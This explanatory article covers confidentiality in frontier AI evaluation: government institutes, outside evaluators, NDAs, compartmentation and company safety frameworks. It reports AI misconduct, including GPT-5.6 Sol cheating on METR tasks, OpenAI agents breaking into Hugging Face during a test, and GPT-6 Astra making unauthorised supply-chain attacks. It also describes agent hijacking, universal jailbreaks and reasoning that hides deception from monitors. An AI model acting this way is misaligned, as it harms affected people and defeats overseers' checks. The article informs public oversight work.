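# Secrecy and trust in the teams that evaluate frontier AI

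## What is a confidential evaluation, and what is kept secret?

A confidential evaluation is a test or review of an AI model, or of the company that built it, that relies on information the public cannot see. Most of these evaluations concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that the institute picks systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, and that the computing power used to train a system is one rough guide to whether it will.

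OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) distinguishes three forms of this work: tests that outsiders design and run, reviews of the company's own methods, and sessions in which specialists try the model on tasks from their field and score its help. A reviewer may also study the company as much as the model. In October 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A risk report is a company's own written assessment of the dangers of its models and the strength of its safeguards. METR's evidence included internal documents, written answers from the company and interviews with key employees.

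AI companies have their own teams that test models during development and before release. Government institutes, mainly the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, test many of the same models and bring knowledge of national security that companies lack. Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are private organisations that work by agreement with the companies. Everyone else, from legislators and officials to ordinary users, sees at most a published conclusion and must decide how much to trust it. Even a fully open evaluation would leave some doubt. The AI Security Institute considers the science too young for anyone to certify that a system is safe.

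Outside testing of this kind goes back to 2023, when OpenAI let independent groups examine early versions of GPT-4 before release, a practice now called pre-deployment testing. The British institute has been building its team since November 2023. The US government founded its own institute the same year and renamed it CAISI in June 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Until recently outsiders often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research objected in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face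 during a test in July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to internal systems or staff. Six METR employees had such access at Anthropic by mid-October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in November. Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) thought the terms fell well short of OpenAI's promise.

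### Four kinds of secret

Hazardous knowledge is information that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. Evaluators both handle and produce it. To test whether a model can help with a biological weapon, they have to work out which steps are difficult and what a correct answer looks like, so the finished test is a partial guide to the weapon. Notes on how they got past a model's safeguards are dangerous for the same reason. In 2024, specialists from the US National Nuclear Security Administration tried to get Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. After a year of such tests, the agency and Anthropic began developing safeguards together.

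An AI company will want to protect a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, because anyone who copies them has the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) puts the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars. It says companies will also want to protect the architecture (the model's internal layout), the training methods, the training data and the details of the model's safeguards. Much of this is ordinary commercial caution. By one estimate it cites, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival who learned the methods would save a great deal of money. A company may also have less respectable motives, such as hiding its training data to protect itself against copyright claims, or staying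 vague about which version of a model the evaluators tested because a different version is on sale.

Evaluators need to keep the content of their tests secret, because once a model may have trained on a question, a right answer may reflect memory rather than skill. Evaluators usually reach a model through the company's computers, where the company could record every question. For this reason the designers of ARC-AGI, a well-known reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and held back the fully private one. Scoring methods can need protection too. Bucknall and colleagues recall the Volkswagen scandal, in which software recognised the official emissions test from details such as the position of the steering wheel and the running time of the engine. They suggest that Volkswagen could hardly have written that software without knowing the test procedure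 so exactly. An AI company would find it easier to game a test, since it generally knows when the test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

State secrets are facts that a government believes would harm national security if disclosed, such as what its agencies know about hostile groups and weak points in computer systems. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber-attack abilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no public definition of that term. Once a model is covered, the government asks participating developers for access to it for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it, according to the Federation of American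 Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that, as of 10 September, the White House had also not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

One piece of information can belong to several of these kinds. For example, a question about a nuclear weapon may be hazardous, useless as a test once leaked, and a state secret.

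### Who may see what

Classification is a government's practice of marking information according to the damage its disclosure could do, with levels such as "secret" and "top secret". A security clearance is the government's decision, usually after a background check, to trust a person with information up to a certain level. The need-to-know rule gives people access to information only if their task requires it, even if they are senior and have clearance. Managers apply this rule through compartmentation, dividing sensitive information so that each person receives only the part their task requires. Organisations can also use both practices for information that is not formally classified. The AI Security Institute, for example, keeps named lists of the people who may see particular commercial information.

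Companies usually have outside evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the evaluator from sharing what it learns. OpenAI has published excerpts from several of its agreements. Under one, confidential information includes unreleased models, all their outputs, and any work the evaluator produced by using them, and the evaluator needs written approval before publishing. Another makes its own terms confidential. A third is less strict, since most of the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers may publish results from model versions that are already available to the public.

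Redaction means removing specified information from a report before publication. Sometimes a black bar or a note marks the gap, but without one, readers cannot tell whether anything was removed.

An evaluator's access to the model itself can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, an evaluator sends requests to the model and reads its answers, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access lets evaluators examine the weights and the computations inside the model, so they can trace how it arrives at an answer or search automatically for inputs that defeat its safeguards. Even an evaluator with full white-box access may still know nothing about how the company trained the model or what happened when staff used it internally, because those facts are in documents,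 logs and people's memories.

### Where the secrets collide

There are reasonable grounds for each kind of secret. The trouble starts when one side needs what the other is hiding, a situation that Bucknall and colleagues describe in set notation. Let Pₘ be the information a model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and Rₑ the information the evaluator requires. A privacy problem exists when the two sets overlap:

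Pₘ ∩ Rₑ ≠ ∅

The problem is mutual when Pₑ ∩ Rₘ is also non-empty, meaning that the evaluator has secrets the owner has some reason to see. A company may have no use for the test questions themselves, but it does want assurance that the testers are staying within agreed limits. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch them work, which would also show it the questions.

The conflict between what evaluators need to know and what companies want to keep secret is clearest with facts about training. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and developers search it for signs of deception. If a company penalised deceptive-looking reasoning during training, the model might have stopped deceiving people, or it might have learned to keep the deception out of its written reasoning. An evaluator could read a thousand innocent transcripts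 and still not know which had happened, unless the company explained how it had trained the model. That explanation is the main evidence about the risk, but it also describes a training method that competitors would like to have. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a person with knowledge of past dealings between companies and evaluators said that overlaps of this sort lead to arguments and redactions.

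Training data cause the same difficulty. Researchers showed that GPT-4 could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams out of typed commands. The result is less impressive if the model had already seen the collections of TikZ animals on the web. Only someone with access to the training data could say how much of the drawing was new.

If a government tester discovers that a model helps with a weapon, the company's engineers would have to fix the model, but some of the details may be state secrets that they have no clearance to hear. The AI Security Institute has acknowledged that it was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that touch on national security.

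### What a reader would have to know

Evaluators can bargain for access, but readers have only the published result. METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June of that year. METR did not believe that the model would make fully automated AI research possible, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

METR's main measurement could not support this on its own. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Sol cheated so often that the result depended on how METR treated the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) if METR discarded those attempts. METR considered none of these figures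 robust and relied instead on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Its summary doesn't name those benchmarks or include the scores.

METR disclosed that it had signed an NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR understood informally that they would look only for confidential material, and it reported changing no conclusions because of their review. OpenAI would still have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to mistake the evaluation for "robust formal oversight".

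To believe a finding of "no serious risk" whose evidence stays private, a reader would need to know:

- Which version of the model the evaluators tested, and whether the company released the same one.
- Whether they could switch off its safeguards. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out.
- What they saw besides the model's answers, what they asked for and did not get, and how long they had. In its early plans the AI Security Institute allowed one to two weeks for a light, automated round of testing and several weeks for the most thorough kind.
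- Whether the company could have recorded the questions, and whether the model recognised that it was under test. METR observed a good deal of reasoning by Sol about its test environment.
- Which facts the evaluators established themselves, and which they accepted on the company's word.
- Whether the evidence supports the conclusion. In May 2026 METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported a conclusion in its February risk report, partly because of the sample size and framing of a survey on model use.
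- Who chose the evaluators and who paid them. OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, though some decline, and it states that payment never depends on the result.
- Who could cut or block the report, and whether the evaluators are free to say so. Apollo Research calls the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) it describes OpenAI's agreement to this right as an essential part of their collaboration.

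## How do British and American government teams test models in secret?

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies that build them. In April 2024 the two bodies, both then called the AI Safety Institute, signed an agreement to test models jointly and share access to them. They still work together, but by late 2026 the British body was publishing regularly and the American one had almost stopped publishing.

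### The British institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By May 2024, six months after it began, it had more than 30 technical researchers and had recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That would put AISI's budget at roughly $80 million. Some AISI staff study chemical and biological risks, and others do red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

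AISI depends on companies for access to unreleased models. It has voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in December 2025 it expanded its work with Google DeepMind under a research memorandum. In May 2026 it added a partnership with Microsoft that covers testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

It works on computer security with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of Britain's signals intelligence agency that advises the public and industry. In September 2025 the two examined whether the software industry's methods for reporting security flaws would also work for flaws in AI safeguards. In 2026 they published work on how defenders of computer networks can use advanced AI. What they tell each other about particular models is not public.

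In October 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave an unusually detailed account of its internal secrecy. Besides named lists that limit who has access to information, it uses two sets of code names, one for the main AI companies and one for pre-deployment tests. Staff use these names in their messages, so a colleague outside the testing team who sees a code name learns little from it. AISI also has to guard what its own researchers make, because a model they have trained further or stripped of its safeguards may be more dangerous than the one the company sent.

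### The American centre

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards and is not a regulator. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made CAISI the US government's main contact for companies that want their commercial AI systems tested.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release. In the same announcement, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it did not break that figure down by company, model or type of risk.

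CAISI also convenes the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. Its members come from across the government, including the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. They may take part in CAISI's evaluations and regularly give feedback. This suits compartmentation well, because CAISI can bring in people who already have knowledge of nuclear weapons or hacking, and are cleared for it, without having to collect all the government's knowledge of these subjects in one office.

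### The course of a test

AISI, CAISI and the companies have disclosed details of separate exercises that together suggest how a government test proceeds. A test starts with an agreement between the company and the government. CAISI's agreements allow for work in classified settings, and CAISI says it kept them flexible because the technology changes quickly. Their full terms are not public, so outsiders don't know what a company may withhold or whether it can object to publication. In August 2026, Representative Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department to explain reports that CAISI had removed documentation about the agreements.

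It is also unclear which models a company has to present. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, warned of an "undisclosed-models loophole" in the executive order of June 2026. A company could finish a powerful model and keep it out of the government's process by telling nobody about it. The think tank wanted the administration to make clear that companies must disclose any system above a set level of capability, whatever its stage of development.

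Next the company gives the testers access to the model. Developers often give CAISI versions whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. AISI asks for both the model that the public will get and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful instructions. AISI also wants to be able to switch the surrounding filters on and off and to train the model further, and it asks for the company's test results to compare with its own.

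CAISI did not say in its announcement whether a model's weights are ever moved to government computers, where the company could not log the tests. AISI asks companies to guarantee that they will not log its tests, and it has since tried a double-blind test with Anthropic, designed to protect both sides' secrets without relying on promises. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI began working on the same problem with the nonprofit OpenMined in March 2026.

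AISI does much of its work before a model arrives. Its staff design the experiments, have them reviewed and draft the report, including the kinds of headline claims they expect to make. This saves time when a release is close. It also makes it harder to choose a more convenient measure after seeing the results, which is why scientists in many fields register their plans in advance. AISI's research directors and outside advisers can compare the final report with the plan, but the public could do so only if it saw the plan.

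AISI begins its testing with automated questions and tasks. If the results are worrying, it moves on to slower work by human experts, who may spend days trying to get dangerous help from the model. In the most serious cases it can run an uplift study, which compares people who use the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. Much less is known about the American tests. CAISI has not disclosed how many of its evaluations took place in classified settings or which agencies joined them, and TRAINS has not named the benchmarks it plans to use.

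The government testers then share their findings with the company in private. AISI tries to do this before release, while the company can still change the model or its safeguards. Some of these exchanges have later become public, usually because the company wrote about them. There is no public count of how often companies have delayed a release because of the findings, or how often they have ignored them.

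There is less information about the final step, deciding what to publish, than about any other. AISI's general account of its methods does not set out who decides or on what grounds. CAISI's announcement does not include informing the public among the purposes of its agreements, which it lists as sharing information, encouraging companies to improve their products, and helping the government understand AI capabilities and international competition.

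### The nuclear-safeguards project

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) have described one case of compartmentation in enough detail to follow. After a year of testing Claude, NNSA's specialists had a good idea of what a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons looked like. Anthropic wanted to build a filter to detect such conversations, but some of the knowledge it needed was classified. NNSA had to find out whether the filter worked. The obvious test was to run it on real conversations and show NNSA the results, but Anthropic had to protect its users' data.

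Each side gave the other a less sensitive substitute. NNSA listed indicators that distinguish possible weapons development from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories as a spam filter sorts email. In place of real conversations, Anthropic generated artificial prompts based on examples from NNSA, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked them against the correct answers. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two sides repeated the exercise.

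This let Anthropic's engineers build the filter without learning the classified reasons behind each indicator, and let NNSA check it without reading anyone's conversations.

In preliminary tests the classifier detected 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures also reveal roughly what the test set contained. Let *p* be the share of prompts that were about weapons. Since there were no false alarms, every error was a missed weapons prompt, so:

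1 − 0.962 = *p* × (1 − 0.948)

This gives *p* ≈ 0.73. If the set had about 300 prompts, only around 80 were harmless. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still wrongly flag nearly 4% of harmless prompts in general, at 95% confidence. Almost every conversation in real use is harmless, so even a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 false alarms per million conversations. The published test was therefore too small to show that the classifier would rarely flag innocent users.

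Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who were sending dangerous-looking prompts without knowing that it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier worked well in practice but gave no error rates for real traffic.

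Compartmentation left each side with something it could not check. Anthropic could not tell whether the list of indicators omitted an important route to a weapon. NNSA's validation covered artificial prompts, which Anthropic found to be more clear-cut than what users write. Other companies would depend on NNSA in the same way. Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's association for frontier AI safety. Nuclear experts at the forum's meetings suggested a way to avoid some of the secrecy. The forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) explains that companies can study whether AI would help someone break into nuclear facilities or steal material, which requires less classified knowledge than studying weapon design, and leave weapon design to people with clearance.

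### Private feedback on ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest account. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system's parts fitted together, and the team later attacked the released version. It found two new security weaknesses. At first the team thought OpenAI's other protections made these weaknesses useless to an attacker. It then got round those protections by combining the weaknesses with agent hijacking, a technique for taking over an AI agent's behaviour through material it reads.

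The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent had access to in that session and impersonated the user on websites they had logged into. CAISI reported the problem immediately, OpenAI fixed it within one business day, and the public learned of it in September.

There is little to object to in the secrecy here, since an early announcement would have helped attackers and the silence lasted only a couple of months. But the detailed account came from the company under test. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed that CAISI had helped find security problems and referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* differs from OpenAI's post on who first dismissed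 the weaknesses as harmless, saying it was OpenAI's engineers. CyberScoop was working from that post, so this is probably a slip, but there was no government report to check it against.

AISI worked with OpenAI for longer. From May 2025 it attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave it helpful-only models, prototypes of safeguards and internal policy documents. OpenAI also let AISI read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor users' conversations, and turned off the mechanism that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week. AISI would find a way past the safeguards, OpenAI would strengthen them, and AISI would try again.

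The exercise produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining its classifiers. AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards for almost any request) took sophisticated techniques. It also set off many warnings, so an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing one.

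The two institutes also tested Anthropic's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak so serious that the company restructured the safeguards instead of patching them, CyberScoop reported.

These cases are good evidence that private feedback can make products safer. They are weaker evidence of how well the system works in general, because companies have much more reason to write about problems they solved quickly than about the others.

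### What the two governments publish

In late 2024 the institutes published joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI has since published evaluations of other named models, including 2026 evaluations of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it trusts, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. This was unwelcome news for OpenAI, whose cooperation AISI depends on, so the voluntary arrangement evidently does not prevent all criticism. AISI has also disclosed an incident in its own cyber testing in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations.

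Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, instead combines two years of evaluations to describe the general direction of AI capabilities. This format lets an institute draw on results that it might be unable to publish one by one, but a reader who doubts a trend cannot easily trace it back to particular tests.

AISI is more open about some risks than others. As of late October 2026, the recent reports on its publication list that cover named commercial models are mostly about hacking or the models' behaviour. Its October posts on biology covered a safeguard for openly available protein models and whether coding agents can rebuild biological software from a published description. Caution about hazardous knowledge would explain the difference, but the public learns least about the models' abilities in biology, where mistakes could be most serious. The publication list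 also doesn't show how many tests AISI ran and never reported.

CAISI used to publish reports too, including a comparison of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models. In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the centre to stop publishing. The newspaper's unnamed sources described a pause while the administration carried out the June executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Later that month, Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about the reports. In November, the Associated Press also found that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

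The halt has not been complete. In July AISI and CAISI released a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that it was worse at hacking than the leading American models whose weights are private. Khanna quoted their finding that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting cyber attacks.

In October the American company Scale AI published DualChem, a test developed with the centre. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly; the best scored about 67%. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale has kept the questions private.

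Neither publication fills the main gap, which is what CAISI learns about unreleased American models, the most sensitive part of its work. Kimi K3 is a foreign model, and the DualChem results come from a private company. The public now hears about CAISI's findings on unreleased American models mainly if the developer chooses to mention them. By contrast, METR published its own measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol and described the conditions it had worked under, despite the restrictions in its agreement with OpenAI.

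### Changes at CAISI since autumn 2026

By mid-October 2026 CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre still had no permanent director. The administration had hired one in April and dismissed him within days, and his successor, Chris Fall, left after a few months. The Associated Press reported that Fall resigned, but Khanna cited reports that the White House had forced him out. The head of NIST has been acting director since.

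The White House has also been taking closer control. On 12 October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials from the Commerce Department to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to a senior Commerce official cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

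The Associated Press gave a slightly different account on 8 November, in which two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, but they agree that influence over the centre is moving from the Commerce Department to the White House. In June the House science committee advanced a bill that would give CAISSI a more settled position, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

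On 4 October Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It is unclear what authority the force has over CAISSI's tests.

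Some people think the centre might gain influence and a larger budget by being closer to the president. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff could alter or tone down its findings to please the industry. The halt in publication makes that worry harder to dismiss, because outsiders have almost no published results to compare and so are less likely to notice a change in tone or a missing test. Congress has not been able to fill the gap so far. According to the House Committee on Science, Space and Technology's *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026), the Commerce Department had gone nearly two years without formally answering any oversight request from the committee's senior Democrat. When the Associated Press asked the White House specific questions about CAISSI, it received a general statement about American leadership in super intelligence.

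## How do AI companies organise their own evaluation teams and limit who knows what?

AI companies can test their models earlier and more often than outsiders, and they decide for themselves what to do about the results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework setting out the dangerous abilities the company looks for and how it plans to respond if it finds them. All three make their own decisions about whether to release a model, but they differ in how clearly they identify who decides.

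### From the tester to the decision-maker

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI set up a Preparedness team for this work in 2023, as AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* records. Other teams watch how customers use released models and pass on what they learn.

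Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance which suggests that the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. Staff collect the scores in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members are safety leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has reached a dangerous level, or ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts or a laboratory study.

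Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open new routes to severe harm, also needs them during development. Staff describe the safeguards in a second report, and the Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to go ahead. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

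Findings can move through OpenAI quickly. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which the company published on 7 August, describes test results from the previous few days on Astra, an unreleased model. The night before, OpenAI had concluded from these results and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra's hacking abilities were at the Critical level. In 2025 it had expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in mid-August OpenAI was still preparing the new version and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

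Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, centres on a risk report that the company promises to publish every three to six months. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write a draft, which colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders criticise. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead.

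They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. An employee's objection should therefore reach the directors even if the chief executive disagrees with it, but usually only after the decision.

Google DeepMind is vaguer about who decides. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff run "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level, at which it could contribute to severe harm without added safeguards. If the model has reached one, they write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An "appropriate governance function" must accept the argument before the model is released, but the framework does not identify this body. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier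 Safety Framework v3.1*, called the framework's one-paragraph governance section "thin".

According to Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026), a forum called Launch Review approves model releases, alongside an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes two more bodies. The Responsibility and Safety Council, led by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice-president Helen King, reviews projects against Google's AI principles, and co-founder Shane Legg leads an AGI Safety Council. These descriptions don't make clear which of the four bodies could stop a release that another had approved.

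### Where a finding can lose force

A finding can have little effect even if the company does not suppress it, partly because the company decides which models its rules cover. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis of a model used only inside the company, if that model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that the risks are greater, even if its testers were already worried.

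The model that testers examined may also differ from the one on sale. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, OpenAI said it had evaluated its latest flagship model at an earlier stage of training and then confirmed the automated results on the final version. Any slower testing by human experts may therefore have covered only the earlier version.

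Testers can miss a model's ability if they don't try hard enough to bring it out. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It had also finished one round of tests three days late. Its policy page still includes this account and the company's judgement that the lapses posed minimal risk (Anthropic, 2026). Because of the late tests, Anthropic lengthened the permitted interval from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

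Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical levels. If a model reaches an alert threshold but staff judge that it is still far from the critical level and poses an acceptable risk, they may change the threshold. This can be sensible, since an alert that comes too early is of little use. But if a later model triggered no alert, an outsider who did not know about the change could not tell whether the model was less dangerous or the threshold had been raised.

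As models improve, evaluating them depends more on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A tester who disagrees with such a conclusion may have no clear test result to cite.

All three companies also leave themselves room to consider what their competitors are doing:

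- OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.
- Google DeepMind may count a release as adding little risk if similar models with few safeguards are already public.
- Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. If that argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report.

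Under its original, stricter policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Since February 2026 its plans have depended partly on what other developers do, although it can still pause whenever it chooses.

OpenAI's executives can also reject their own experts' advice, since the company's Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. One critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards don't specify the level of assurance OpenAI needs, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Without such a standard, leaders could overrule a cautious recommendation and still claim to have followed the framework.

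### Who can object

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the company's major releases, according to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). The committee and the full board reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model, and in its *Update on safety and security practices* OpenAI promised them regular reports on later assessments. The board can overrule OpenAI's executives, but it relies on them and their staff for much of its information.

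At Anthropic, the Trust gained the power in April 2026 to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers. Employees can report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. The second route matters because the officer approves releases, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives complaints about breaches, and these roles could conflict. If a complaint concerns the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives a quarterly update on employees' reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate.

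OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about how it carries out its framework. Complaints procedures like this one work best when someone has broken a rule, and offer less to a tester who thinks the executives followed every step but came to the wrong conclusion.

### Limits on what employees know

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal secrecy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, the newspaper described "information tenting", under which employees could enter only the projects they had specific clearance for. While OpenAI was developing o1, code-named "Strawberry", staff working on it could discuss it only with colleagues who had access. The newspaper relied on several unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

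OpenAI's own documents support the general picture, but not the details about Strawberry. The company mentioned expanding its internal information controls when it described the review of o1. Its Preparedness Framework lets employees request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. For the weights of unreleased models, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists encryption, detailed logs and a rule that more than one person must approve access.

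Anthropic published a fuller description in October 2024, as a non-binding plan. It intended to use several clearance levels and set permissions for each role, even for training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training). Researchers would have tools that let them work without direct access to the weights. Employees who needed direct access would have to give a reason, use a physical security device and get a colleague's approval, and their access would be temporary. Anthropic also planned to place fake weights on its systems as bait for intruders.

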